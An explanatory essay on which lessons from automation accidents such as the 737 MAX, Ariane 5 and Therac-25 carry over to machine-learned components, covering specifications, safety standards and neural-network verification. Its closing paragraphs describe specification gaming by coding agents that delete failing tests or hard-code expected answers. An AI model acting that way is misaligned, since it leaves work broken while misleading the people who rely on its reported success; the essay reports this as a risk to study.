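# Which lessons of deterministic automation failures apply to machine-learned components

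## The precedents, learned components and what it means for a lesson to transfer

Automation has a long accident record. Flight-control computers, rocket guidance systems and power-grid alarm systems have all failed with serious results, and most of them ran on control software whose rules engineers had written by hand. After each accident, investigators worked out which rule, sensor or assumption had failed, and engineers and regulators changed their practice. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply those lessons to learned components. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, such as a pedestrian detector in a car or the language model inside a software agent. Some of the old lessons may not transfer, because they may have depended on engineers having written the rules that the system follows.

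### Four accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s airliner. Boeing gave it larger engines and, because the 737 sits low to the ground, mounted them further forward on the wings. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, this made the plane pitch up at certain stages of flight. Pitching up increases the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and beyond a certain angle the wing stalls and no longer holds the plane up. IEEE Spectrum's *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer* explains that the engine housings themselves produced lift at high angles of attack, which made the problem worse. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack grew too large. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into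 the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. On both flights MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and pushed the nose down again after the pilots had raised it.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had several causes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes them to design flaws, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. *The Boeing 737 MAX* (Herkert, Borenstein and Miller, 2020) also cites Boeing's lack of openness about the new software and the pressure to keep pace with Airbus. Each cause has its own lesson, and some of these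 lessons may apply to learned components while others may not.

One of three older accidents discussed alongside the 737 MAX is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, according to the official finding quoted in the AI Incident Database's *AI Safety, Leaking Abstractions and Boeing’s 737 Max 8* (2019). The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled an aircraft that could still fly.

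Ariane 5 Flight 501, the first launch of a new European rocket, failed in June 1996 about forty seconds after lift-off. Its navigation software came from the slower Ariane 4, and on the new trajectory a value related to horizontal speed grew too large for the 16-bit number meant to hold it. The main and backup navigation units ran the same code, and both shut down.

The Northeast blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, a software fault had disabled the control-room alarms without any warning to the operators. They kept working from out-of-date information while their power lines failed one after another.

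### How a learned component is made

MCAS is an example of a written rule. Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* describes it as a "flight control law" that activates only when the nose approaches an unusually high angle, the pilot is flying manually, and the flaps (the wing panels that pilots extend for take-off and landing) are up. Much simplified, the rule is "if the angle of attack exceeds X, trim the nose down". An engineer chose X, can say why, and can change it. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what will happen if the sensor wrongly reports an angle above X.

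Nobody can write a comparable rule for recognising a pedestrian. A camera frame is an array of a million or more pixels, and people appear in it at every size, in every kind of clothing, half hidden behind parked cars. So engineers collect a large number of street images and pay people to draw a box around each pedestrian. They then choose a neural network, which is a very long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. At first these are more or less random and the output is useless. Training consists of running the images through the network, measuring how far its boxes are from the human ones, and nudging every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error, over and over. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ images, $y_i$ its human label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ a measure of error, training looks for

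$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

That line requires only a low average error on the images the engineers happened to collect. It refers to pedestrians only through the labels, and it requires nothing for images outside the collection. In practice the engineers also test the network on images they kept out of training, and if the results are good enough, they freeze the parameters and install the network in the car. There it performs inference, which means it applies the fixed formula to each new camera frame and outputs boxes, each with a score. The car's other software decides what to do about them.

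A frozen detector of this kind is as deterministic as MCAS, because the same frame produces the same boxes every time, apart from small numerical effects of the hardware. The familiar contrast between "deterministic" automation and AI is therefore slightly inaccurate. The two differ in where their behaviour comes from and whether anyone can read the logic behind it. Language models are made in a similar way, but with text instead of images and with further rounds of training. Their output usually involves some randomness, because the software that runs them picks each next word by a weighted draw.

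Safety engineers use standard terms for what they want to see before a system goes into service. A specification states what a component must do for every input it may receive. Verification is checking, by reading, analysis or test, that the component meets the specification. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Stating the use includes setting an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as dry roads in daylight below a certain speed. The guidance code on Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4 but failed outside the conditions its engineers had designed it for.

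Certification is narrower than assurance. It is a formal finding by an authority or its delegate that a product meets the applicable rules. A product can meet those rules and still be unsafe. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as proof that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

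### The argument that the lessons carry over

John Mongan and Marc Kohli, radiologists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), made the case for transfer early and explicitly. Their commentary appeared in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in March 2020 and, as the publication list in UCSF's *Marc Kohli, MD* gives the subtitle, drew "Five Lessons for Radiology from the 737 MAX Disasters". Two trade outlets, HealthExec and Diagnostic Imaging, summarised the five with quotations:

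1. A failing system can be worse than no system. Designers should not assume that the worst failure merely returns users to where they were before the AI arrived. Mongan's example is a program that ranks scans by urgency: if the algorithm and the hospital's software disagree on whether a high number means urgent, the sickest patients go to the bottom of the list.
2. Connecting an algorithm to its inputs and outputs takes as much care as writing it. Tests should cover the complete installed system, and the system should use whatever other inputs it reasonably can to check that its data are valid.
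3. The people who work with the system must know that it is there, and must train on what it does and how it is likely to go wrong. In radiology this matters most for software that users never see at work, such as AI that reconstructs an image before the doctor looks at it.
4. A system that acts without waiting for a human should announce that it is acting, and should have an off switch that is quick to use and stays off. Most radiology AI at the time only advised a human, so this was a warning about later products.
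5. Regulation is necessary but may not be enough, especially where the regulator delegates review to the company under review. Diagnostic Imaging connected this to Pre-Cert, a pilot scheme, since closed, in which the US Food and Drug Administration vetted software developers as well as their products.

Both outlets introduced the lessons with a mistake. Diagnostic Imaging wrote that the two planes "crashed due to AI failure", and HealthExec called MCAS an "AI-incorporating application". MCAS was a flight control law with conditions that engineers had written, and it learned nothing from data. The mistake has proved durable. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, a scholarly paper on combining human and computer forecasts, describes pilots raising the nose and "the AI" lowering it again. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020),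 goes as far as giving a reason: MCAS counts as AI because it "infers from sensor inputs to adjust flight controls". A thermostat would pass that test. (Software generated the entry's text, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view.)

The distinction matters because if MCAS had been a learned component, its lessons would apply more or less directly to other learned components. Since it was not, writers need to argue that the lessons transfer, and calling MCAS "AI" lets them skip that argument. In the passage that HealthExec quotes, Mongan and Kohli move from a sentence about "automated systems" to one about "an artificially intelligent system" as though the first settled the second.

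The 2019 essay in the AI Incident Database, first published on Medium, had used the crashes to write about AI safety before their commentary did. Its diagnosis, nearly the reverse of the press accounts, was that MCAS had too little intelligence for the job Boeing gave it. Boeing meant MCAS to make the MAX feel like the older 737, the essay argues, so pilots learned to fly an imitation of an aircraft, and when a sensor failed, the imitation broke and left them with a real aircraft they did not understand. On this account, software with that job would need enough intelligence to notice that its own sensors were wrong.

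Medical writers have continued to use the analogy. *A Healthcare Frame for the Boeing Crashes*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, asked whether doctors would soon be fighting automated safety systems as the pilots had. RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, repeated the five lessons in an article on trust in AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* draws on aviation's broader experience with automation and recommends, among other things, that clinicians do a minimum amount of practice without AI help. As late as December 2024, a paper on how radiologists assess AI products was titled *Avoiding Boeing 737 Max moments* (Geis, 2024). Some of this work comes from one circle of colleagues, since Geis had written on AI ethics with Kohli, and the number of papers is weak evidence that the analogy is sound.

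### Two questions

A lesson transfers unchanged if the cause of the accident also operates in learned components and the remedy doesn't rely on a property they lack. If the cause is present but the remedy depends on, say, an engineer reading the code line by line, the danger remains without the old protection, so the lesson needs changing. If the cause is absent, the lesson doesn't transfer.

Whether a lesson transfers depends largely on how specifically one describes the cause of the failure. "The designers made faulty assumptions" is true of almost every accident and suggests no particular remedy. "The value was too large for a 16-bit number" fits Ariane 5 exactly but has little to do with how a pedestrian detector misses a pedestrian. A description between these two, "engineers reused a component outside the conditions they had built it for", can also apply to a detector trained in one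 city and sold in another. The useful level of detail is the one that suggests a remedy, and two people who disagree about whether a lesson transfers may only be describing the cause at different levels.

Mongan and Kohli's third lesson, that operators must know the system is there, easily applies to learned components. HealthExec reports that at a meeting with Boeing after the Lion Air crash, an American Airlines pilot complained that "These guys didn't even know the damn system [MCAS] was on the airplane". According to a complaint quoted in the AI Incident Database essay, 1,400 pages of documentation mentioned MCAS only once, in the list of abbreviations, with no explanation. The crew had minutes to work out what was causing the plane's behaviour, and the source was a system they had never heard of. They would have been just as surprised if a neural network had lowered the nose. The remedy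 is to describe the function in the manual, including what it controls and how to switch it off, and to train people on it. The manufacturer can do this for a learned component too, because it needs to know only that it installed the component and what it connected the component to.

*Explainable AI* opens with the same complaint about uninformed pilots and argues for AI that can explain its decisions. That remedy addresses a different problem from the one pilots had with MCAS. Anyone who had MCAS's rules could explain what it did, but Boeing had not passed that explanation on to pilots.

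Disclosure did not prevent the second crash, though. HealthExec describes both crews as "wholly unaware" of MCAS, which fits Lion Air, but Boeing described the system in a message to airlines in November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian flight. The lesson also requires training people on what the system does and how it may go wrong, which is harder when nobody wrote the behaviour down. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* gives an example from 2017, when Google sent a balloon to provide internet access in flooded Peru. The AI guidance system kept steering off course and the engineers kept taking over, until they realised that it had discovered tacking, the zig-zag that sailors use to exploit the wind. The engineers knew the guidance system was aboard, but they could not have put tacking in its manual because none of them had designed it.

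## Whether the precedents were failures of code or of requirements

One general argument for applying most of the old lessons to learned components is that the famous accidents came mostly from wrong requirements, mismatched interfaces and false assumptions, and seldom from coding mistakes. Systems with learned components also have requirements, interfaces and assumptions, so the lessons would apply however engineers made the component.

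The argument relies on sorting faults by where they arose. In a coding fault, the engineers correctly decided what the program should do, but it does something else, for example because of a misplaced decimal point. In a requirements fault, the program does what the engineers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing or left something out. An interaction fault arises between components that each work as their builders intended, as when one program sends figures in English units and another reads them as metric.

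### The evidence from spacecraft

Robyn Lutz supplied early numbers for the argument. Lutz, in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (1993), studied 387 errors that turned up when NASA tested the assembled software of its Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each one she asked what was wrong with the program, which human error had produced the fault, and what weakness in the development process had made that human error likely. The faults in the programs fell into four groups:

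- Behavioural faults, where a function exists but does not do what the requirements ask. These made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
- Operating faults, where the software omits a required operation, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- Conditional faults, nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit. Of these, 73% were safety-related.
- Interface faults, where the software interacts incorrectly with other parts of the system.

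Lutz's case rests on the human errors behind the faults. Behavioural, operating and conditional faults, the largest group, came mainly from engineers who had not recognised or understood a requirement, even though software that departs from its functional requirements sounds like bad code. In nearly half of the safety-related cases of this kind, a requirement was missing. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers.

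But her sample probably favours requirements errors, because it contains only errors that survived until late testing, and by then programmers' own tests would have removed many simple coding mistakes. Testers also caught these errors, so the study cannot show what causes accidents.

*The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, examines five losses from the late 1990s, including Ariane 5. She concluded that in all but one, the software did what its designers required and the requirements were wrong.

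Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is her clearest case, although the explanation for its loss is only the most likely one. The lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or risk tipping over, so each leg carried a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The same sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew this, and one sentence in the software requirements would have covered it, but the requirements did not mention it and the software designers made no allowance for it. At a height of 40 metres the software started using the sensor data, took the earlier false signal for a landing and shut the engines down. The lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

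### Whether MCAS met its specification

MCAS appears to fit the same pattern, because the design flaws and the assumptions about pilots that the House committee staff blamed are faults in what Boeing asked the software to do. Bergstra and Burgess (2020) argue in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* that Boeing's announced repair, a redesign of the algorithm, does not imply that the old software contained a defect. They say the old software may have "implemented the design promises with perfect fidelity" while the promises were at fault. Both were outsiders who had not seen the specification, and they offer this as a possibility. They also list four candidate flaws in Boeing's software process, including a questionable safety classification and requirements that were unfamiliar to the engineers.

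Boeing had to settle what MCAS was for before anyone could write code for how it used the plane's angle-of-attack sensors. The obvious advice after the crashes was to use both sensors instead of one, but that doesn't specify what MCAS should do when the two disagree. If MCAS exists to prevent stalls, failing to act in a real stall is the worse error, so it should act when either sensor reads too high. If it exists only to keep the plane's handling within the rules, acting without cause is the worse error, so it should wait until both sensors agree. A programmer could implement either version without a bug, and it would still be wrong if it didn't match the purpose of MCAS.

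### Accidents that did come from code

Some of the best-known software accidents involved coding faults. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first. An operator who corrected the treatment settings quickly could change them while the machine was still preparing for the old ones. The machine could then fire a full-strength beam without the parts that should have spread and weakened it. FirstEnergy's alarm software, which failed in the 2003 blackout, also had a race condition. The requirement for working alarms was sound, but two processes altered the same data at the same moment, and the alarm program got stuck in a loop.

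*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by NASA software specialist Lorraine Prokop, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Prokop classifies ten (18%) as programming errors in the traditional sense, including Therac-25, the blackout and Ariane 5. She classifies 22 (40%), including the 737 MAX, as cases of missing code, which engineers could have prevented by adding code. One incident is in both categories and 24 are in neither. Many of those 24 involved wrong stored data, wrong commands or faulty logic. Her count therefore supports the claim that programming errors are a minority, but it does not show that most of the incidents were requirements errors.

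Prokop also remarks that in all 55 cases one could argue the software "performed exactly as programmed". A computer executes whatever instructions it has, so the phrase is also true of a race condition and cannot distinguish MCAS from the Therac-25. They differ in whether the software did what its engineers had decided it should do.

### How the answer depends on where one stops

Prokop classifies the Ariane 5 failure as a programming error and Leveson classifies it as a requirements error, both with good reason. The immediate fault was a number conversion without protection against overflow. According to lecture slides by Easterbrook (2005), the engineers had left out the protection to keep the processor's workload below 80%, after an analysis showed that the overflow was physically impossible on Ariane 4. They kept the code for Ariane 5 because they thought it unwise to change software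 that worked. Leveson adds that the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the requirements, for reasons the accident report doesn't explain. The classification depends on how far back one traces the causes, from the coding fault to a requirements fault and then to a management one.

The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter over a mix-up of units is just as hard to classify. Leveson sets out three accounts that place the fault differently. The official investigation faulted programmers for not following the interface specification. The journalist James Oberg reported that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had never specified the units. The developers said they had replaced an old equation without noticing that it contained a conversion factor of 4.45.

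Johnson and Holloway argue in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures* (2006) that hindsight makes almost every failure look like a requirements failure, because after an accident anyone can write the requirement that would have prevented it. They compare two surveys of bug reports, one of which traced 24% of bugs to requirements and the other 8%. They attribute the gap to the classification schemes, since one survey used nine top-level categories and the other several dozen. They treat the often-repeated claim that over 90% of safety-critical failures are requirements errors as a sweeping generalisation. The writer they quote for the claim admits that the study behind it "has become folklore".

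One example is a Boeing 717 that lost an engine shortly after leaving Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. Both channels of the engine's electronic controller had failed. One had a memory error, made more likely by how its designers chose to fill unused memory, a choice that could be called a wrong assumption about the operating environment. The other had cracked solder joints. Blaming the requirements would have been accurate about half of the failure but would have missed the hardware weakness that both channels shared.

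The objection counts against the percentages more than against the argument. A lesson can transfer even if the cause behind it was not the main one in most accidents. False assumptions were plainly among the causes of the Mars Polar Lander, Ariane 5 and 737 MAX accidents, and a perfect programmer working from the same requirements would not have removed them.

### Faults around a learned component and faults inside it

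A system built around a learned component can rest on false assumptions as easily as one built around hand-written code. The mix-up over urgency in Mongan's scan-ranking example is an interaction fault, and it would do the same harm if a written formula had scored the scans instead of a neural network. A car with a pedestrian detector also contains ordinary code that decides how high a detection score must be before the car brakes, and a badly chosen threshold there is a conditional fault in Lutz's sense. Both kinds of software can also fail when reused outside their intended conditions, as happened on Ariane 5.

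But the argument leaves out the component itself. A detector can miss a man carrying a mattress even when the requirement is right (the car must brake for anyone in the road), the interfaces are right and the training software has no bugs. Lutz would probably have called this a behavioural fault. Her next step was to look for the human error behind it, but here there may not be one. Sometimes there is, as when the team collected no images taken at night, an omission much like a missing requirement. In other cases the training images included plenty of people carrying large objects, and the network still gets this one wrong because training only reduced its average error. There is then no human misunderstanding to find and no faulty line of code to correct.

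The nearest precedents for such a fault are the Therac-25 and the blackout alarms, which the argument sets aside. In both cases the requirement was right and the behaviour was wrong. They are imperfect matches, because engineers regard a race condition as a defect to remove, whereas they install a detector knowing that it will be wrong on some share of images. The usual repair for a coding fault, finding and rewriting the bad code, is therefore of little use here. Hardware interlocks are a remedy that does not depend on readable code. On an earlier model, these physical safeguards stopped a dangerous beam whatever the software did, but the manufacturer left them off the Therac-25. An interlock gives the same protection whether the wrong command comes from a race condition or from trained parameters, provided that it can detect the dangerous state without relying on the component.

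### Where the difference is only one of degree

Older software usually lacked a complete specification too. Leveson found that specifications usually describe normal operation well and abnormal conditions poorly. They rarely state what the software must *not* do, partly because standards and industry practice often forbid requirements in that form. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers on complex systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment. In 2007 a group of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that requirements in practice are ever detailed enough to cover such a case, and suspects that a realistic test would have been a better way to find it. She judges that nine of her 55 incidents, including the 737 MAX, arose from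 things the engineers could not reasonably have known beforehand. Learned components make these old problems of incomplete specifications and unforeseen inputs worse. In perception, even the central task lacks a full specification.

People also did not always understand the code they had. In April 1999 a Titan rocket put a military satellite into a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant. Of the five losses Leveson examines, this is the only one she attributes to such a slip. Before launch the software reported a roll rate of zero, although a rocket on the pad turns with the Earth. A guidance engineer at the site noticed and left a voicemail, but she never spoke directly to the engineers who had designed the constants, who were the only people who understood them.

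*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) presents two almost identical factorial programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell, that return different answers for the factorial of 30. The OCaml program fails because the language's ordinary integers have a fixed size and the true answer is too large to fit, the same kind of overflow that destroyed Ariane 5. Most readers would miss this, but someone who knows the rules of both languages can work out from the text which program fails, at what number and why, and can then change the integer type. Reading a list of a neural network's parameters doesn't let anyone find and repair a fault this way, so on this point hand-written and learned components differ in kind.

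## Components without a specification

Engineers can write many requirements for a learned component. A carmaker can require a pedestrian detector to process thirty frames a second, fit into a given amount of memory and output its boxes in a fixed format. But nobody can define, precisely enough to check, which images contain a pedestrian. The claimed difference from hand-written control software is that nothing specifies the right output for every input in the component's central task. If the claim is correct, engineers need a substitute for the advice to get the requirements right and then check the software against them.

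### What the car standard assumes

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of car electronics, works by refinement. Engineers list the hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely, and set a safety goal for each. They turn the goals into functional requirements, then technical ones, then hardware and software requirements, checking each set against the one before it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews the standard's software requirements one by one and finds that this procedure assumes complete safety requirements. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be fully refined, because the next step would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

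Salay and Czarnecki reject the argument that labelled training images serve as the specification by showing the right output for many inputs. Unlike a specification, a training set does not cover inputs that nobody has seen yet. Its examples may not represent what the car will meet, and dangerous situations tend to be rare among them. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the network to the examples, so the network will agree with them within the limits of its design and the training method.

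Salay and Czarnecki counted how many of the standard's recommended methods engineers could still use without a specification, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. About half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods could no longer be used, even assuming that people could read the component's logic. These figures don't measure how much less safe the car would be, because some methods matter more than others.

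Their first remedy is for a team to check, before using machine learning, whether it can specify the safety requirement completely, and to write ordinary code if it can. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified completely, because radar and laser sensors can find solid objects without classifying them. A car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian, so it does not need to recognise them. This stricter requirement is not enough when the car must treat people differently from other objects, for instance if it cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles.

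### Partial substitutes

Where the learned component has to stay, engineers can specify the data instead of the behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki propose written requirements that the data cover the whole range of inputs, with more examples where an error would be more dangerous. A team might divide street images by light, weather and distance, then require a minimum number of images for each combination. This would catch a lack of night-time images, but only because someone thought to list light as a dimension. A network can also fail on cases its training data covered well.

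Performance targets for each class of condition partly address that weakness. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, and 5% of the test examples are from night-time. Its overall miss rate is $0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$, which obscures the poor night-time performance that a separate target would reveal. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a network trained on German road signs. It classified 96% of German test signs correctly, 88% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though its developers had removed the types of sign that don't occur in the German set.

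A performance target is a rate, so it doesn't specify which inputs a component may fail on. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians at night could meet its target while missing nearly everyone in a wheelchair. A specification would rule that out, but a target does so only if someone has defined wheelchair users as a separate class.

A description of the operational design domain also limits the problem, by stating the conditions in which the component may be used. Experts usually write this description early in a project. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often give the range of each parameter but struggle to describe how the parameters depend on one another. For example, an aircraft's safe landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. A list of separate ranges would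 allow combinations that should be excluded.

Their alternative is to derive the domain from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets a smooth bump, a function $\alpha_i$ that equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the bumps into one score for any new condition $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big).$$

The score is high if $x$ lies close to at least one recorded condition, or fairly close to several. A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which engineers set using held-out data and a stated tolerance for wrongly excluding good conditions. If the data include conditions known to lie outside, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until those conditions score well below the threshold. The same data always give the same domain, whatever order they arrive in, so a certifier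 can reproduce it.

The method captures dependencies that a table of ranges would miss, and it cautiously treats unrecorded conditions as outside the domain unless they resemble recorded ones. But people still choose which parameters to record and which samples count as inside. If low sun blinds the camera and nobody recorded the sun's angle, the method cannot separate the bad conditions from the good ones. Even a perfect description of the domain specifies only where a detector may operate, not what it should output there.

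The remaining substitute does constrain the output. A partial specification is a statement that must hold for all inputs but doesn't settle the right answer for each one. Salay and Czarnecki give examples for pedestrians. Being under eight feet tall is a necessary condition, or nearly so, which means a detector that reports a ten-foot pedestrian has almost certainly made a mistake. Having a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected and standing up, is close to a sufficient condition. Someone in a wheelchair fails it and is still a pedestrian. Another kind of statement is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output alone. If $g$ adds snow to an image and $f$ is the detector's yes-or-no answer, the requirement is

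$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

Engineers can test whether a detector satisfies an invariant without having to define what a pedestrian is, and they can also use the invariant to generate extra training images. But a detector that answers "no" to every image satisfies it too, so an invariant is useful only alongside other requirements.

Conditions about a pedestrian's body, such as "has two legs", face what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. To check this condition against an image, engineers need a definition of a leg in pixels, which is no easier to write than a definition of a pedestrian. A stick-figure model of the body can help because software can fit it to an image and people can inspect it, but such models still learn part of their content from examples.

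### A learned component with a specification

The grounding problem does not arise when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes in the distance to another aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. It gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. The table was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to approximate it in under three megabytes.

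These networks therefore have something that a pedestrian detector lacks, an independent statement of what they should do. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used the system to show that software could prove properties of a neural network for every input in a region. They had 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. Each had five inputs and 300 internal nodes called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

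$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

If one knows which of the 300 nodes are "on" and which are "off", the network reduces to linear equations that standard methods can solve quickly, but there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex starts by searching for an input that would violate the property, and lets some nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule. It repairs those nodes one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repeated repairs fail. Any consistent solution it finds is a counterexample, and if it rules out every case, the property holds throughout the region. For the ten properties tested, the splits never came close to 300 levels deep.

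| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved on 41, out of time on 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved on all |
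| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |
| Three further properties, each for one region of inputs | 1 each | Proved |

The counterexample for the "weak left" property was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Engineers handle bugs in hand-written code in much the same way, by finding a violation of a stated requirement and repairing the component, although they edit the code instead of retraining. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not have proved that no bad input remained.

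The proofs had limits. Proving the first property alone took about four and a half days of computing. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues did not claim its answers were mathematically guaranteed. They proved properties of the advice and left to future work whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other.

ACAS Xu is also an awkward example to generalize from, since its table was a complete specification and most teams turn to machine learning because they don't have one. Salay and Czarnecki's rule is that a team with a complete specification should write ordinary code, and ACAS Xu could have used the table directly if it had fitted into memory.

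### What verification can handle in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which drew eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool scores by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, with less than two minutes for each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

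On the main set of 3,373 tasks, the winning tool solved 94%. That total overstates what the tools can do, because almost a third of the tasks concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Image networks are harder to verify. The winner solved 38 of the 60 tasks in a set whose designer had deliberately included very difficult ones. One of the image classifiers used for that set labels 84% of its test images correctly. A tool could prove for only 66% of the images, within about 17 minutes, that the label was correct and would stay the same if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255.

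Network size is no longer the only obstacle to verification. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The larger difference is in what the properties cover. For image networks, most properties require the answer to stay the same under small changes to one particular picture. One set requires an indoor robot's classifier to keep its answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof is valid for the picture tested, but it does not show how the network will handle a new picture or whether it recognises pedestrians in general.

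The competition does include properties that cover all the states a system can reach, for control tasks such as keeping a machine within safe limits. These tasks have two to six inputs, and three tools solved all twelve tasks. So formal proof works best where engineers can state the requirement in terms of the inputs. For perception, engineers would still lack a definition of a pedestrian even with faster tools. The competition reports for both years still call neural-network verification an open problem.

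### When the specification itself is wrong

Even with a specification, engineers may still have to judge whether a network's behaviour is acceptable, as the table of ACAS Xu results shows. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated the stated property by rating "clear" as the worst advice for some distant, slow aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. That judgement may well be right, but it meant relaxing the requirement to fit the networks, and an assessor would want to know whether the engineers would have accepted the same behaviour before they saw the result.

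Even the table is an imperfect standard. It has separate entries, while the networks' outputs vary smoothly between them, and Katz and colleagues note that the networks can sometimes do better than the table. Where the two disagree, the table may be wrong. If the table rests on a mistaken assumption about how aircraft behave, networks that match it perfectly will repeat the mistake, much as MCAS may have worked exactly as Boeing specified.

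Specialists in formal proof have trouble with this too. Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed for rounding errors by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small margin. This changed the problem, so one tool could prove that a property held while another submitted a counterexample from just outside the limits, and both could count as correct under the rules. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule for 2026 and acknowledged that borderline cases remain.

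A wrong specification still has some value because it exposes disagreements. When the property failed, someone had to decide whether "clear" was the best advice for a distant aircraft, which nobody would have had a reason to check without a stated property.

The same question is more pressing for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using other software tools. An agent's specification is often a sentence of instructions plus some way of measuring success. Suppose a company asks an agent to change a program until it passes all its tests. The agent could fix the program, but it could also delete the failing tests or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Either shortcut would meet the measure of success and leave the program broken. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the stated objective in a way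 that defeats its purpose.

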